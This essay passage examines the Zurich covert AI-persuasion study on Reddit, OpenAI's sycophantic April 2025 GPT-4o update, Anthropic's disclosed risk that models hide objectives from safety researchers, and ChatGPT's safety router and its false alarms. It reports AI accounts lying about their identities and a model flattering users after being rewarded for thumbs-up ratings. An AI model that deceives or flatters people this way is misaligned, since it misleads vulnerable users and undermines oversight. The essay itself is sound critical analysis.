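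The true advantage may be smaller. The AI commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded the 583 that had since disappeared from the forum, leaving 478. If people whose minds had not changed were more likely to delete their posts, discarding those posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. A rough calculation puts a floor under the result. With equal groups, the rates in the table imply about 70 deltas. Had none of the discarded posts produced a delta, the overall rate would have been

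70 / 1,061 ≈ 7%

which is still more than twice the human rate. So the AI probably was more persuasive than the average commenter, by an uncertain amount.

A delta is also a weak measure of persuasion. Some users may award one for a good argument without changing their minds, and nobody checked what these users believed a month later.

The researchers had software guess the ethnicity and politics of about 350 people, assuming the three groups were equal in size, but the draft contains no good evidence that this profiling helped. The personalised comments did only about one percentage point better than the generic ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

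### Was the secrecy necessary?

The researchers wrote on Reddit that "an unaware setting was necessary" because people who know about a study don't behave like the targets of a real influence campaign. Ethics committees can waive consent for that reason when the risk is low. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says the knowledge gained must also justify the loss of consent, and researchers must let people withdraw their data afterwards.

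Few critics disputed that the subject mattered. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told The Washington Post that he agreed with the researchers about the challenge AI poses but not about how to study it. But their main finding was not very new. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that it fitted earlier laboratory results. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that OpenAI had also used material from r/changemyview to test how persuasive its models were, without posting anything there.

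The experiment added evidence from a working forum, where AI comments compete with human ones and readers can ignore them. The researchers reported that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, and warned that networks of bots "could seamlessly blend into online communities". Users may have been easy to fool, but the researchers did not mention in the draft that Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of their 34 accounts, whether or not it knew that AI was behind them.

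Researchers can get people's consent to a persuasion study without telling them beforehand whether the persuader is a human or an AI. In February 2025, while the Zurich accounts were still posting, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) had human and AI persuaders try to influence consenting participants as they took a quiz, and revealed afterwards which persuaders were AIs. Participants in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) also agreed to take part and learned only afterwards that they had been talking to an AI.

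The largest comparison with skilled humans came later, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Its 6,923 participants talked to an unidentified partner, and AI shifted their opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate real money to charity. Because the participants had agreed to take part, the researchers could contact them again five to ten months later, when the effect of AI on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A delta could not have shown this decline, which matters a good deal for judging the danger.

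These studies don't fully replace a field experiment. Participants were paid to spend about 14 minutes discussing a political issue, while strangers online might leave after one message, and people who volunteer for studies may be unusual. The Zurich researchers had a point about realism, but r/changemyview was an odd place to look for it, because its users had asked strangers to change their minds. They knew that commenters were trying to persuade them, just not that some of the commenters were software. Experiments with consent can reproduce that situation fairly well. Neither they nor the Zurich experiment shows how AI affects people who aren't expecting an argument.

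The invented identities are even harder to justify. The researchers randomly varied what the AI knew about the user and how they had trained it, but not whether it lied about itself, so they could not tell whether a false story about abuse made a comment more persuasive. They could have banned such stories and still compared their three conditions. Instead, they exposed people to the kind of manipulation they were warning about. Hurst thought the AI posing as a trauma therapist would probably have been enough to stop the study from counting as low-risk, although she admitted that she might not have foreseen it if she had been on the committee.

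### Who paid for it

The users most at risk were those who replied to the AI accounts posing as survivors and counsellors. Someone who had lived through abuse might have replied with their own story, believing that the other person understood, and later discovered that they had been writing to an AI. Nobody knows how many people did this. The researchers also could not know how vulnerable any reader was, because they had only guessed at a few demographic facts.

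The false identities also affected people who had never visited the forum. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, lists the marginalised groups that the AI impersonated among those the researchers wronged. A made-up Black opponent of Black Lives Matter, for example, gives readers false evidence of what Black people think.

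The moderators spent unpaid time negotiating with the researchers, filing the complaint, writing a long explanation, locking the AI comments and dealing with a discussion of some 1,500 replies. MacGregor, who had left most other social media because it was so hostile, said he felt violated.

The experiment may also harm other researchers. The Coalition warned that companies use scandals like this one to justify refusing scientists access, while continuing to experiment on their own users. One member of the Zurich team wrote to a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

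The researchers lost their publication, and the public got an unpublished draft whose findings mostly agreed with those of safer studies. The clearest benefit was better detection of bots on Reddit, which came from the scandal rather than the study's results.

### Harm to a community

Even if everyone whose post received an AI reply had agreed to it beforehand, other people would still have read the threads, argued with the invented survivors and perhaps changed their own minds. Researchers could in theory ask all of them for consent too, but the experiment could still damage trust on the forum. Members of r/changemyview take one another's personal stories more or less at face value, and the debates depend on this. Individual members can't consent to losing that trust on behalf of everyone else who benefits from it.

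The researchers called their 10 to 15 comments a day negligible beside the forum's daily total of about 7,000. That is reasonable as a measure of exposure, at about 0.2% of comments, but the damage to trust doesn't shrink in proportion. Readers who learn that some comments were fake can't tell which others are, so they may start to doubt honest ones. A real survivor who tells their story may have to prove that they are a real person. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

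Some readers of Retraction Watch replied that this trust was misplaced because Reddit was already full of bots. They may be right about Reddit in general, but if the forum already had a problem with bots, adding more made it worse. The researchers could have reported evidence of the problem without contributing to it. Their experiment also harmed a community that had a rule against such bots and the volunteers who enforced it.

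Hurst thinks the moderators have a role similar to that of the head of a school. Researchers who want to study pupils ask the school first, because someone there has taken on the duty of protecting it. In The Atlantic, Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado Boulder, says the Reddit experiment felt "a lot more personal" to its subjects than Facebook's had.

The moderators said they would have refused if the researchers had asked. A refusal would have prevented the harm, but the research could still have gone ahead in another form. The forum had taken part in other studies, and a moderator told Retraction Watch that the moderators were happy to give data and help to researchers who approached them beforehand. They might have agreed with the researchers on a test that used archived debates, or one in which members volunteered to receive replies that might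 come from AI. The moderators could also have ruled out invented trauma immediately, since they knew what people discussed on the forum.

Moderators can speak for a forum's rules, but they can't consent to the profiling of an individual member. Giving moderators a veto could also protect a community that deserves scrutiny, such as one that organises harassment. An ethics committee might reasonably let researchers observe a forum like that without asking its moderators. It would need a much better reason to let them deceive members of a forum that was doing no harm.

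### The 2026 reanalysis

After the scandal, Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the AI comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Kokil Jaidka and Saifuddin Ahmed, two communication researchers in Singapore, analysed 1,532 of these comments from 33 accounts. They used a language model to label each comment for the identities it mentioned or claimed, the kinds of authority it relied on, and signs of common reasoning errors.

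The AI claimed a personal identity, such as a race, a profession or a history of trauma, in 657 comments (43%). It appealed to first-hand experience, which it could not have had, in 991 (65%). The researchers checked every comment before posting, so they must have let hundreds of false claims through. The AI also disagreed with or corrected the user in 93% of comments and cited outside sources, such as laws or studies, in 75%.

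Other results are less reliable. Jaidka and Ahmed report that 46% of comments targeted the user's identity, but their examples include passing mentions of "teenagers" and "American tourists", so the label seems to have been applied to more than personal targeting. They describe confirmation bias as especially common but found it in only 24% of comments, less often than four of the other seven errors they looked for. Two people checked 400 of the model's labels for reasoning errors and agreed with about 95% of them. Because Jaidka and Ahmed had used the same 400 cases to improve the model's instructions, they treat that figure as an upper limit.

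They also found that the AI relied on authority far more often than human users of the forum. The human figures came from earlier studies, not from the same threads, so different topics may explain some of the gap. The archive also did not identify which comments belonged to which condition. The reanalysis is good evidence of how often the AI lied about itself, but it can't establish whether the lies persuaded people.

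### Whether anyone should use the data

The moderators opposed publication because it would reward the researchers and encourage others to do the same. They saw losing the paper as a reasonable penalty. The university first answered that the insights were too important to suppress. Throwing away the results would not undo the harm.

The moderators' argument is strong against the original team, whose careers would have benefited from the paper. It is weaker against outsiders like Jaidka and Ahmed, who had no part in the experiment and whose work exposes what the accounts did. The prospect of someone else publishing an audit would hardly encourage researchers to run another covert study.

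It also matters whose data it is. The users never agreed to let anyone guess their ethnicity or record whether an AI had changed their minds, and Hurst's conditions would have let them withdraw that information. The personal details in the AI comments were invented. The moderators had at first left these comments visible because members had "a right to know" what the accounts had written. Jaidka and Ahmed studied only these comments, which is probably the most defensible use of anything the experiment produced.

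Even AI comments can be risky to share. The UK AI Security Institute does not let researchers share transcripts from its persuasion studies, partly because they contain personal data and partly because transcripts labelled with how much each person's opinion changed could help someone train a more persuasive model. The second concern also applies to the Reddit comments, because readers could see which ones had earned deltas.

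People may object to research on their community even when nobody has deceived them. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper based on Reddit posts. Its authors had reported ethical approval, but they retracted the paper after complaints. A 2021 review of studies using Reddit data found that only 13.9% mentioned an ethics board or anything similar.

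The Zurich researchers abandoned publication and closed public access to their draft, but Retraction Watch had kept a copy, and journalists had already repeated the claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. That figure is still circulating, though it never went through the peer review that might have corrected it.

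## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and the case for learning from release

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began telling people what they wanted to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. It flattered them, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained what went wrong in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

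The Zurich researchers set out to study how people respond to manipulation, whereas OpenAI meant to improve its product and discovered the problem by giving the update to everyone. AI companies often defend this way of finding faults by arguing that some appear only in real use.

### How the update came to flatter people

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the ones that scored well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the chatbot behaves.

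The April update combined changes to how ChatGPT used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

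Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. To see how that can happen, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 3 points higher than a flattering one, and each of two changes adds 2 points to the flattering answer. The honest answer still wins by 1 point with either change alone, but loses by 1 point with both.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI also tested the combined model before releasing it. It ran offline evaluations, which score a model on stored sets of questions without involving users. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users who might use ChatGPT to harm others. OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health, and ran an A/B test on a small number of users.

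The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, including emotional reliance on chatbots, but it had not yet made their work part of the launch process.

In the A/B test, the users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to launch. A week later it said this was "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the expert testers.

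Later reporting suggests that user preference strongly influenced the decision. In November 2025 The New York Times reported, citing OpenAI employees, that people who received this version during testing were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. More frequent use is commercially attractive, and one would expect a chatbot that flatters people to encourage it.

The A/B test had a more basic flaw. OpenAI judged the results by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, by which of two answers users preferred and by how they used the service, but it had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks. A good thumbs-up score therefore showed that the training had worked, but not that the result was good for anyone.

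People harmed by flattery may also enjoy it. Someone in a manic episode who plans to spend their savings on a business might be delighted when ChatGPT praises the plan, and click thumbs-up. In most product tests, harmed users are dissatisfied often enough that complaints serve as a warning, but here the users in most danger could have been among the most satisfied. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in its first post, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

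OpenAI could have tested for flattery without involving the public. Its staff could have written a few hundred messages that a responsible adviser would object to, such as a plan to stop taking prescribed medicine, and counted how often each version of the model agreed. This would not have shown how flattery affects a person over several weeks, but it could have shown that the new version was more flattering than the old one.

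### Who was exposed

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored use of the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday it saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some people therefore had the update for about five days, though in a milder form from Sunday night.

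About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI did not publish how many of them talked to the new version, but the number was presumably very large. Nobody outside the company knew about the change in advance, because OpenAI expected it to be subtle and didn't announce it.

For most of these people, the harm was small. They may have received useless praise for an essay, or a worse answer than they would have had the week before. The people most at risk were those who asked about something serious when their judgement was already impaired or they had nobody else to ask. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the updated model as endorsing harmful statements. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote some. That user was testing the chatbot,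 but others may have made similar requests in earnest. The update may also have harmed bystanders, such as a partner or colleague ChatGPT encouraged a user to be angry with.

OpenAI wrote afterwards that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before, and that such advice had not been a primary focus of its safety work. So that work had given less attention to the users with the most to lose.

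### The case for learning from release

OpenAI defended releasing models gradually and learning from their use well before the April 2025 update. *Our approach to AI safety*, published in April 2023, argued that no amount of laboratory research could predict all the ways people would use or abuse the company's technology, so learning from real use was essential to making later systems safer. After the 2025 update, OpenAI made a narrower argument, writing that for subtle problems such as changes in tone, "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users".

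Learning from release has considerable merit, because developers write laboratory tests for the uses they have in mind and the public finds others. Even very careful developers might not have predicted how quickly people would turn to ChatGPT for advice about their marriages and mental health. OpenAI learned of that shift because people were already using the product.

Early failures may also prevent worse ones, because a flaw that reaches users today can be corrected before people rely on AI more heavily and companies give it more power to act for them. The April update led OpenAI to promise to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression. If it kept those promises, the April failure made later users safer. If OpenAI had instead kept its models in a laboratory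 for several more years, it might have released a more capable system with the same flaw to people who had never used a chatbot.

The speed of the discovery also supports OpenAI's position, since two days of full release revealed a problem that the small A/B test had missed.

But this was not the small early failure that the argument requires. OpenAI went from a small test to all its users in two days, which is too fast for a staged release to limit much damage. It could have spent a week at 1% of users. People noticed the flattery and complained about it over a weekend, so 1% of ChatGPT's users, or some five million people a week, would probably have been enough to expose it, particularly if OpenAI had asked them what had changed instead of counting their clicks.

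Sycophancy was also foreseeable. The company had discussed it and had published guidelines saying that its models should not flatter users. Learning from release is a reasonable way to find problems that nobody could have anticipated, but it is a poor excuse for missing one that the company knew about and had no test for.

OpenAI proposed an opt-in "alpha" phase in which interested users would try some updates before launch. This would put the first risks on volunteers, who at least know they are using something unfinished.

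### Release as an experiment on the public

Linnet Taylor, who studies data and AI governance at Tilburg University, thinks the whole practice is research on people without the usual protections. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she argues that two decades of software in "continual beta", permanently unfinished and under observation, have accustomed people to being test subjects. She calls generative AI an extreme case, with "no formal mechanism for considering potential harms".

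Taylor's other examples include payment and biometric systems tested in refugee camps, where people can hardly refuse. The European Union's "regulatory sandboxes" let companies test AI systems on real people under supervision. Taylor doubts that these can contain generative AI, because companies are already building it into widely used software and the sandbox has no clear boundary. She also objects that much current regulation makes individuals responsible for using AI safely, even though they are the ones being experimented on. On that view, advising ChatGPT users to double-check its answers shifts the work of testing onto them.

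OpenAI's full release exposed far more people than its A/B test, with no better protection. By the Belmont Report's distinction between research and merely trying something new, only the A/B test was an experiment, so Taylor's use of the word may seem too broad. But a rule that covered only the test would have the same loophole as the DETOUR Act.

Joost Mollen, a philosopher who writes about experiments outside the laboratory, accepts more of OpenAI's case than Taylor does. In *LLMs beyond the lab*, he agrees that developers learn things about language models from real use that they could not learn in a laboratory. He worries that private companies keep much of this knowledge while the public bears much of the risk, with little independent oversight.

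The most practical proposal comes from Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology. He argued in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) that society can't know all the effects of a new technology before introducing it, so its introduction is unavoidably a kind of experiment. He did not conclude that companies should stop. Instead he drew up 16 conditions for a responsible experiment, based on the same principles that govern medical research. Several of them apply directly to the April update:

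| Van de Poel's condition | What happened in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| There is no other reasonable way to learn the same thing | OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy offline |
| Those in charge monitor the experiment and are willing to stop it | OpenAI watched early use and withdrew the update within days |
| They contain the risks and increase the scale deliberately | OpenAI went from a small A/B test to all users in two days |
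| The subjects know about it | OpenAI did not announce the update |
| The subjects can withdraw | Users could leave ChatGPT, but had no warning that they might want to |
| Vulnerable people are kept out or receive extra protection | OpenAI checked answers about suicide and health, but did not test for sycophancy |
| Harm is reversible, or else those harmed receive compensation | OpenAI restored the old model but announced no compensation |

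OpenAI did well on stopping the update and badly on most of the other criteria. The update was only partly reversible. The company could restore the old model in a day, but it could not undo a user's resignation or a week without medication.

Another of van de Poel's conditions, that a democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment, is harder to apply. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and no parliament or regulator could sensibly debate each of them. Such a body could instead approve the company's testing procedure once and then check whether the company followed it. A company can meet most of the other conditions on its own, and doing so would not have delayed this update by more than a few weeks.

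Doctors also learn from the release of new drugs. Some side effects are so rare that doctors discover them only after millions of people have taken a drug. But before a drug is released, the manufacturer has to test it on progressively larger groups of volunteers and convince a regulator that its benefits outweigh its risks. Learning from release is much easier to defend when it follows a process like that.

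### Anthropic's customers and its investors

These questions came up again in October 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, prepared to sell shares to the public. Companies going public in the United States must publish a prospectus that describes the risks to investors. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 in that of its rival SpaceX.

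Some of these warnings concern how much the company can know before it releases a model. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour "are incomplete" and that people had already got around them. Anthropic also warned that AI could outpace the company's "ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reported that models are getting better at hiding their objectives from safety researchers, and that Anthropic said this might reduce its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions.

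If testing before release becomes less reliable, companies will have to learn more from what happens afterwards, and a larger share of the risk will fall on users and bystanders. That makes the title of Barnes (2026), *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, a fair description of where things are heading. Barnes credits Anthropic with trying to make its products safe but writes that "troubling questions remain". The warnings in a prospectus are weaker evidence than they may appear, because companies list every danger they can think of, partly so that shareholders can't sue them later for failing to disclose one.

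Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the company wrote far less about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. This seems sensible, because Anthropic's investors have a legal right to a long account of what might go wrong, but someone who asks Claude about a lump on their neck does not.

Anthropic does have one formal obligation to such people. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct" and its public mission, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). However, under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only stockholders can sue to enforce that duty. A user harmed by an update would need some other legal claim.

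### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Many people have gone to court saying that ChatGPT harmed them or their relatives. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, deepened their son's isolation and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying in its reply to the court that Adam had misused the service, that he had shown signs of suicidal thinking for years, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

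Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the April update, so it can't have contributed to his death. If his parents' allegations are true, GPT-4o was dangerous before the update, and restoring an earlier version did not make it safe.

Other private suits followed. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more on 14 October 2026, after about a dozen earlier ones (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). California courts are handling many of these cases together.

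On the same day, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share long passages of text. Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was not. They say ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also describe the sycophancy of some models as a way of manipulating users and making them dependent, and allege that OpenAI hurried from one release to the next without enough safety testing. Iowa has filed a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous AI agents, which brings the ethics of live testing itself before a court.

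OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company said no system could be perfect, pointed to its parental controls and break reminders, and offered to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The state cases are at an early stage, and the courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

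### Why one person's harm is hard to prove

An A/B test can be too small to reveal a rare but serious harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 of every million ChatGPT users have a serious mental health crisis in an ordinary week, and that a bad update raises the number to 60. Among 500 million users, the update would cause 5,000 extra crises in a week, which is a public health disaster. In an A/B test with 100,000 people in each group, the company should expect about five crises in one group and six in the other, a difference that would give it no reason to worry.

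A person who had a crisis that week would have trouble proving that the update caused it. If *a* is the usual rate and *b* is the rate with the update, then for a user about whom nothing else is known,

probability that the update caused the crisis = (b − a) / b

With these numbers that is 10/60, or about 17%. In an American civil case, a claimant normally has to show that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a cause of the harm. On statistics alone, no claimant could show this unless the update had more than doubled the rate of crises, to over 100 per million, so OpenAI could have caused thousands of crises and still win every individual case.

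Real claimants may have transcripts of the conversations as well as statistics. A transcript in which a chatbot praises someone's plan to stop taking medicine, followed by a message saying they have stopped, is much better evidence than an average. But people in distress often turn to a chatbot because they are already getting worse, so even a damning transcript may not show whether the conversation caused the crisis. OpenAI relies partly on this point in its reply to the Raine family.

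Users can't compare the withdrawn update with the version it replaced, because OpenAI no longer offers the update. A single bad reply also doesn't show that the update made bad replies more common, since chatbots give different answers to the same message. OpenAI has the records that could settle this, including which version answered each message and the A/B test results, but a claimant may need a court order to see them.

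The state attorneys general have chosen a route that avoids some of these problems. A state that sues over misleading safety claims generally has to prove that the company misled consumers, but not what caused any particular death. However, penalties usually go to the state and may do little for the people who were hurt. No-fault compensation would spare those people from having to prove negligence, but they would still need to show that the update harmed them.

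## ChatGPT's safety switch and other safeguards tried on paying users

Five months after withdrawing its flattering April update to GPT-4o, OpenAI began testing a safety router, which sends sensitive ChatGPT messages to a more cautious model. The router could help people in distress, who had been most at risk from that update. Its drawbacks mostly affected other users, including subscribers who had paid to choose their own model.

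### How the router worked and how users found out

OpenAI announced the plan on 2 September 2025, a week after writing in *Helping people when they need it most* that "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in a crisis weighed heavily on it. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it said the router would soon send some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through a problem before it answers. The router would do this whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI justified the change by saying that reasoning models had followed its safety guidelines more consistently in tests and were harder to manipulate.

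When the router classed a message as sensitive, a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations answered it. ChatGPT did not tell users about the switch. According to lex-au's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, users discovered the switching on 27 September from telemetry, the data that software records about its own operation. The telemetry showed messages going to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Nick Turley of OpenAI confirmed the test the next day. He said the company wanted to "learn from real-world use before a wider rollout", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*.

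The Decoder reported that a technical review by the user Lex found that the router often switched models for harmless emotional or personal messages and for questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness. *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a switch after a subscriber asked about imaginary company politics. The subscriber also complained that the chat then stayed on the restricted model. This contradicts Turley's statement that switches were temporary, though it may have been a bug. These reports establish that false alarms happened, but not how often.

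### What users objected to and what OpenAI changed

Many subscribers felt that OpenAI was treating them like children. TechRadar compared their situation to watching television with the parental controls locked on in a home without children. Subscribers also asked why they could choose a model if OpenAI could override their choice.

The complaints continued in November, when OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about its new GPT-5.1 model. Users said the router had reacted to venting about work and to fictional violence in games of Dungeons & Dragons, according to The Decoder. They wanted paying customers to be able to turn the router off. Some neurodivergent users and people under stress who had relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts found it harder to use now that it reacted so cautiously, and one accused OpenAI of discrimination.

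Most ChatGPT users never choose a model, so the people who complained on Reddit were not typical. Users the router had helped through a bad night would also have little reason to post about it.

OpenAI changed the system several times. On 3 October 2025 it updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to distress, and began sending it sensitive messages from users who had chosen a model that doesn't reason at length. This gave people faster answers, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In February 2026 the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which many subscribers had wanted to keep.

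In May 2026 OpenAI announced "safety summaries", short notes about worrying parts of earlier conversations that help ChatGPT interpret later ones. A question about medicine doses, for example, might mean something different from a person who had talked about suicide the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 39% in its tests of suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations. In ordinary chats, people had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes. But the notes reduce users' privacy somewhat, because OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and they may describe the worst moments of someone's life.

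### Whether the switch helps people in distress

The best published evidence is indirect. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to difficult messages. They found that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o did, and 39% fewer in other mental health conversations. The comparison is useful because many users who objected to the switch had chosen GPT-4o. However, the experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and they did not know what happened to anyone who received the answers.

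OpenAI also used software to grade answers to more than 1,000 hard mental health conversations. The August version of GPT-5 Instant met the company's standard in 27% of them and the October version in about 92%. These figures probably exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025), and most other models will look better on a collection of one model's failures.

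None of these results compares distressed users whom the router switched to another model with similar users it did not switch. Switching may have made people more likely to call a helpline, or it may have made them feel rejected and close the window. An abrupt change of tone could hurt someone who had been confiding in a familiar model.

OpenAI could have investigated this with an A/B test of borderline messages, where it had no strong reason to think either model was better. A few days later, it could have asked people in both groups how they were and whether they had sought help. Including people with clear signs of suicidal planning would be much harder to justify, because the company would be denying half of them a safeguard it believed in.

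The published results support improving the default model more than they do switching people between models. A better default also reaches distressed people the router misses, and doesn't interrupt anyone's conversation.

### How many people the router would switch by mistake

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was more than a million people a week (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*).

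OpenAI has not published the router's error rates. Suppose that in a week it switches 90% of the people who show these signs, and also 1% of everyone else. If *p* is the share of users who show the signs, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

people wrongly switched for each one rightly switched = f(1 − p) / (d × p)

With these numbers, the ratio of wrong switches to right ones is (0.01 × 0.9985) / (0.9 × 0.0015), or about 7.4. Among 800 million users, the router would rightly switch 1.08 million people, wrongly switch about 8 million and miss 120,000.

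OpenAI accepts that it has to tolerate some false alarms, and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company can make the router more or less sensitive, but catching more people in danger generally means more false alarms. The error rates below are invented to show how this might work:

| Setting | Rightly switched per 100,000 users | Wrongly switched per 100,000 users | Wrongly switched for each one rightly switched |
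|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70%, false alarm rate 0.2% | 105 | 200 | 1.9 |
| Catches 90%, false alarm rate 1% | 135 | 999 | 7.4 |
| Catches 95%, false alarm rate 3% | 143 | 2,996 | 21 |

Raising the detection rate from 90% to 95% would catch seven or eight more people per 100,000 and wrongly switch about 2,000 more. That is roughly 270 false alarms for each extra person caught, compared with the average of 21.

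The result also depends on which users the router should switch. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heavy emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If all of these people should be switched too, and the groups don't overlap, the middle setting produces only three false alarms for each correct switch. All of OpenAI's estimates are uncertain because it uses imperfect detectors to find these rare conversations.

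### When many people may bear a small cost for a few

On the middle setting, the router does more good than harm if the average benefit to a rightly switched person is more than 7.4 times the average harm to a wrongly switched one. The benefit could easily be that large. Even if the switch prevented only one suicide attempt for every 10,000 people it rightly moved, the resulting 74,000 false alarms would be worth it if each meant just one stilted answer. But if the switch doesn't help people in distress, no false alarm is worth it, so evidence of benefits, which is missing from OpenAI, matters more than the exact error rates.

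False alarms also affect some users more than others. Suppose the router wrongly moves one in every 1,000 harmless messages, at random. Someone who sends ten messages a week has a 1% chance of at least one false alarm that week, while someone who sends 500 has a 39% chance. In practice the difference between users may be greater, because people who write about painful feelings or violent fiction are more likely to set off the router.

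Asking everyone to put up with an occasional false alarm is fair in much the same way as insurance, since anyone might one day be in distress. This argument is weaker when the same people are interrupted every week, especially if they are neurodivergent or already struggling, because they bear most of the burden of a safeguard that is supposed to protect everyone.

OpenAI could reduce that burden by letting users request a second answer from their chosen model after they have seen the cautious one. This would preserve much of the protection, because a person in danger would still see the safer answer first. A permanent off switch is riskier, since someone might use it while well and then have no safeguard in a crisis. OpenAI also has its own reasons for caution, because Adam Raine's parents had sued it a month before the test began and the safeguard may help it in court.

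### Meta's test on suspicious accounts

Meta tested harsher safeguards on about 2.1 million Facebook and Instagram accounts in 2023. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes software that chooses how to respond to accounts that appear to use bots to collect other people's data, a practice called scraping. Its options included showing a warning, asking for a code sent by text message, logging the account out and temporarily disabling it. The software learned from experience which response reduced scraping most without driving away genuine users.

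The researchers randomly assigned suspicious accounts either to this software or to Meta's existing rules. The software reduced scraping by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook. It did not significantly reduce the number of days people used either service. Bug reports, which often come from users who think Meta has blocked them by mistake, rose 12% on Instagram, but that could have been chance.

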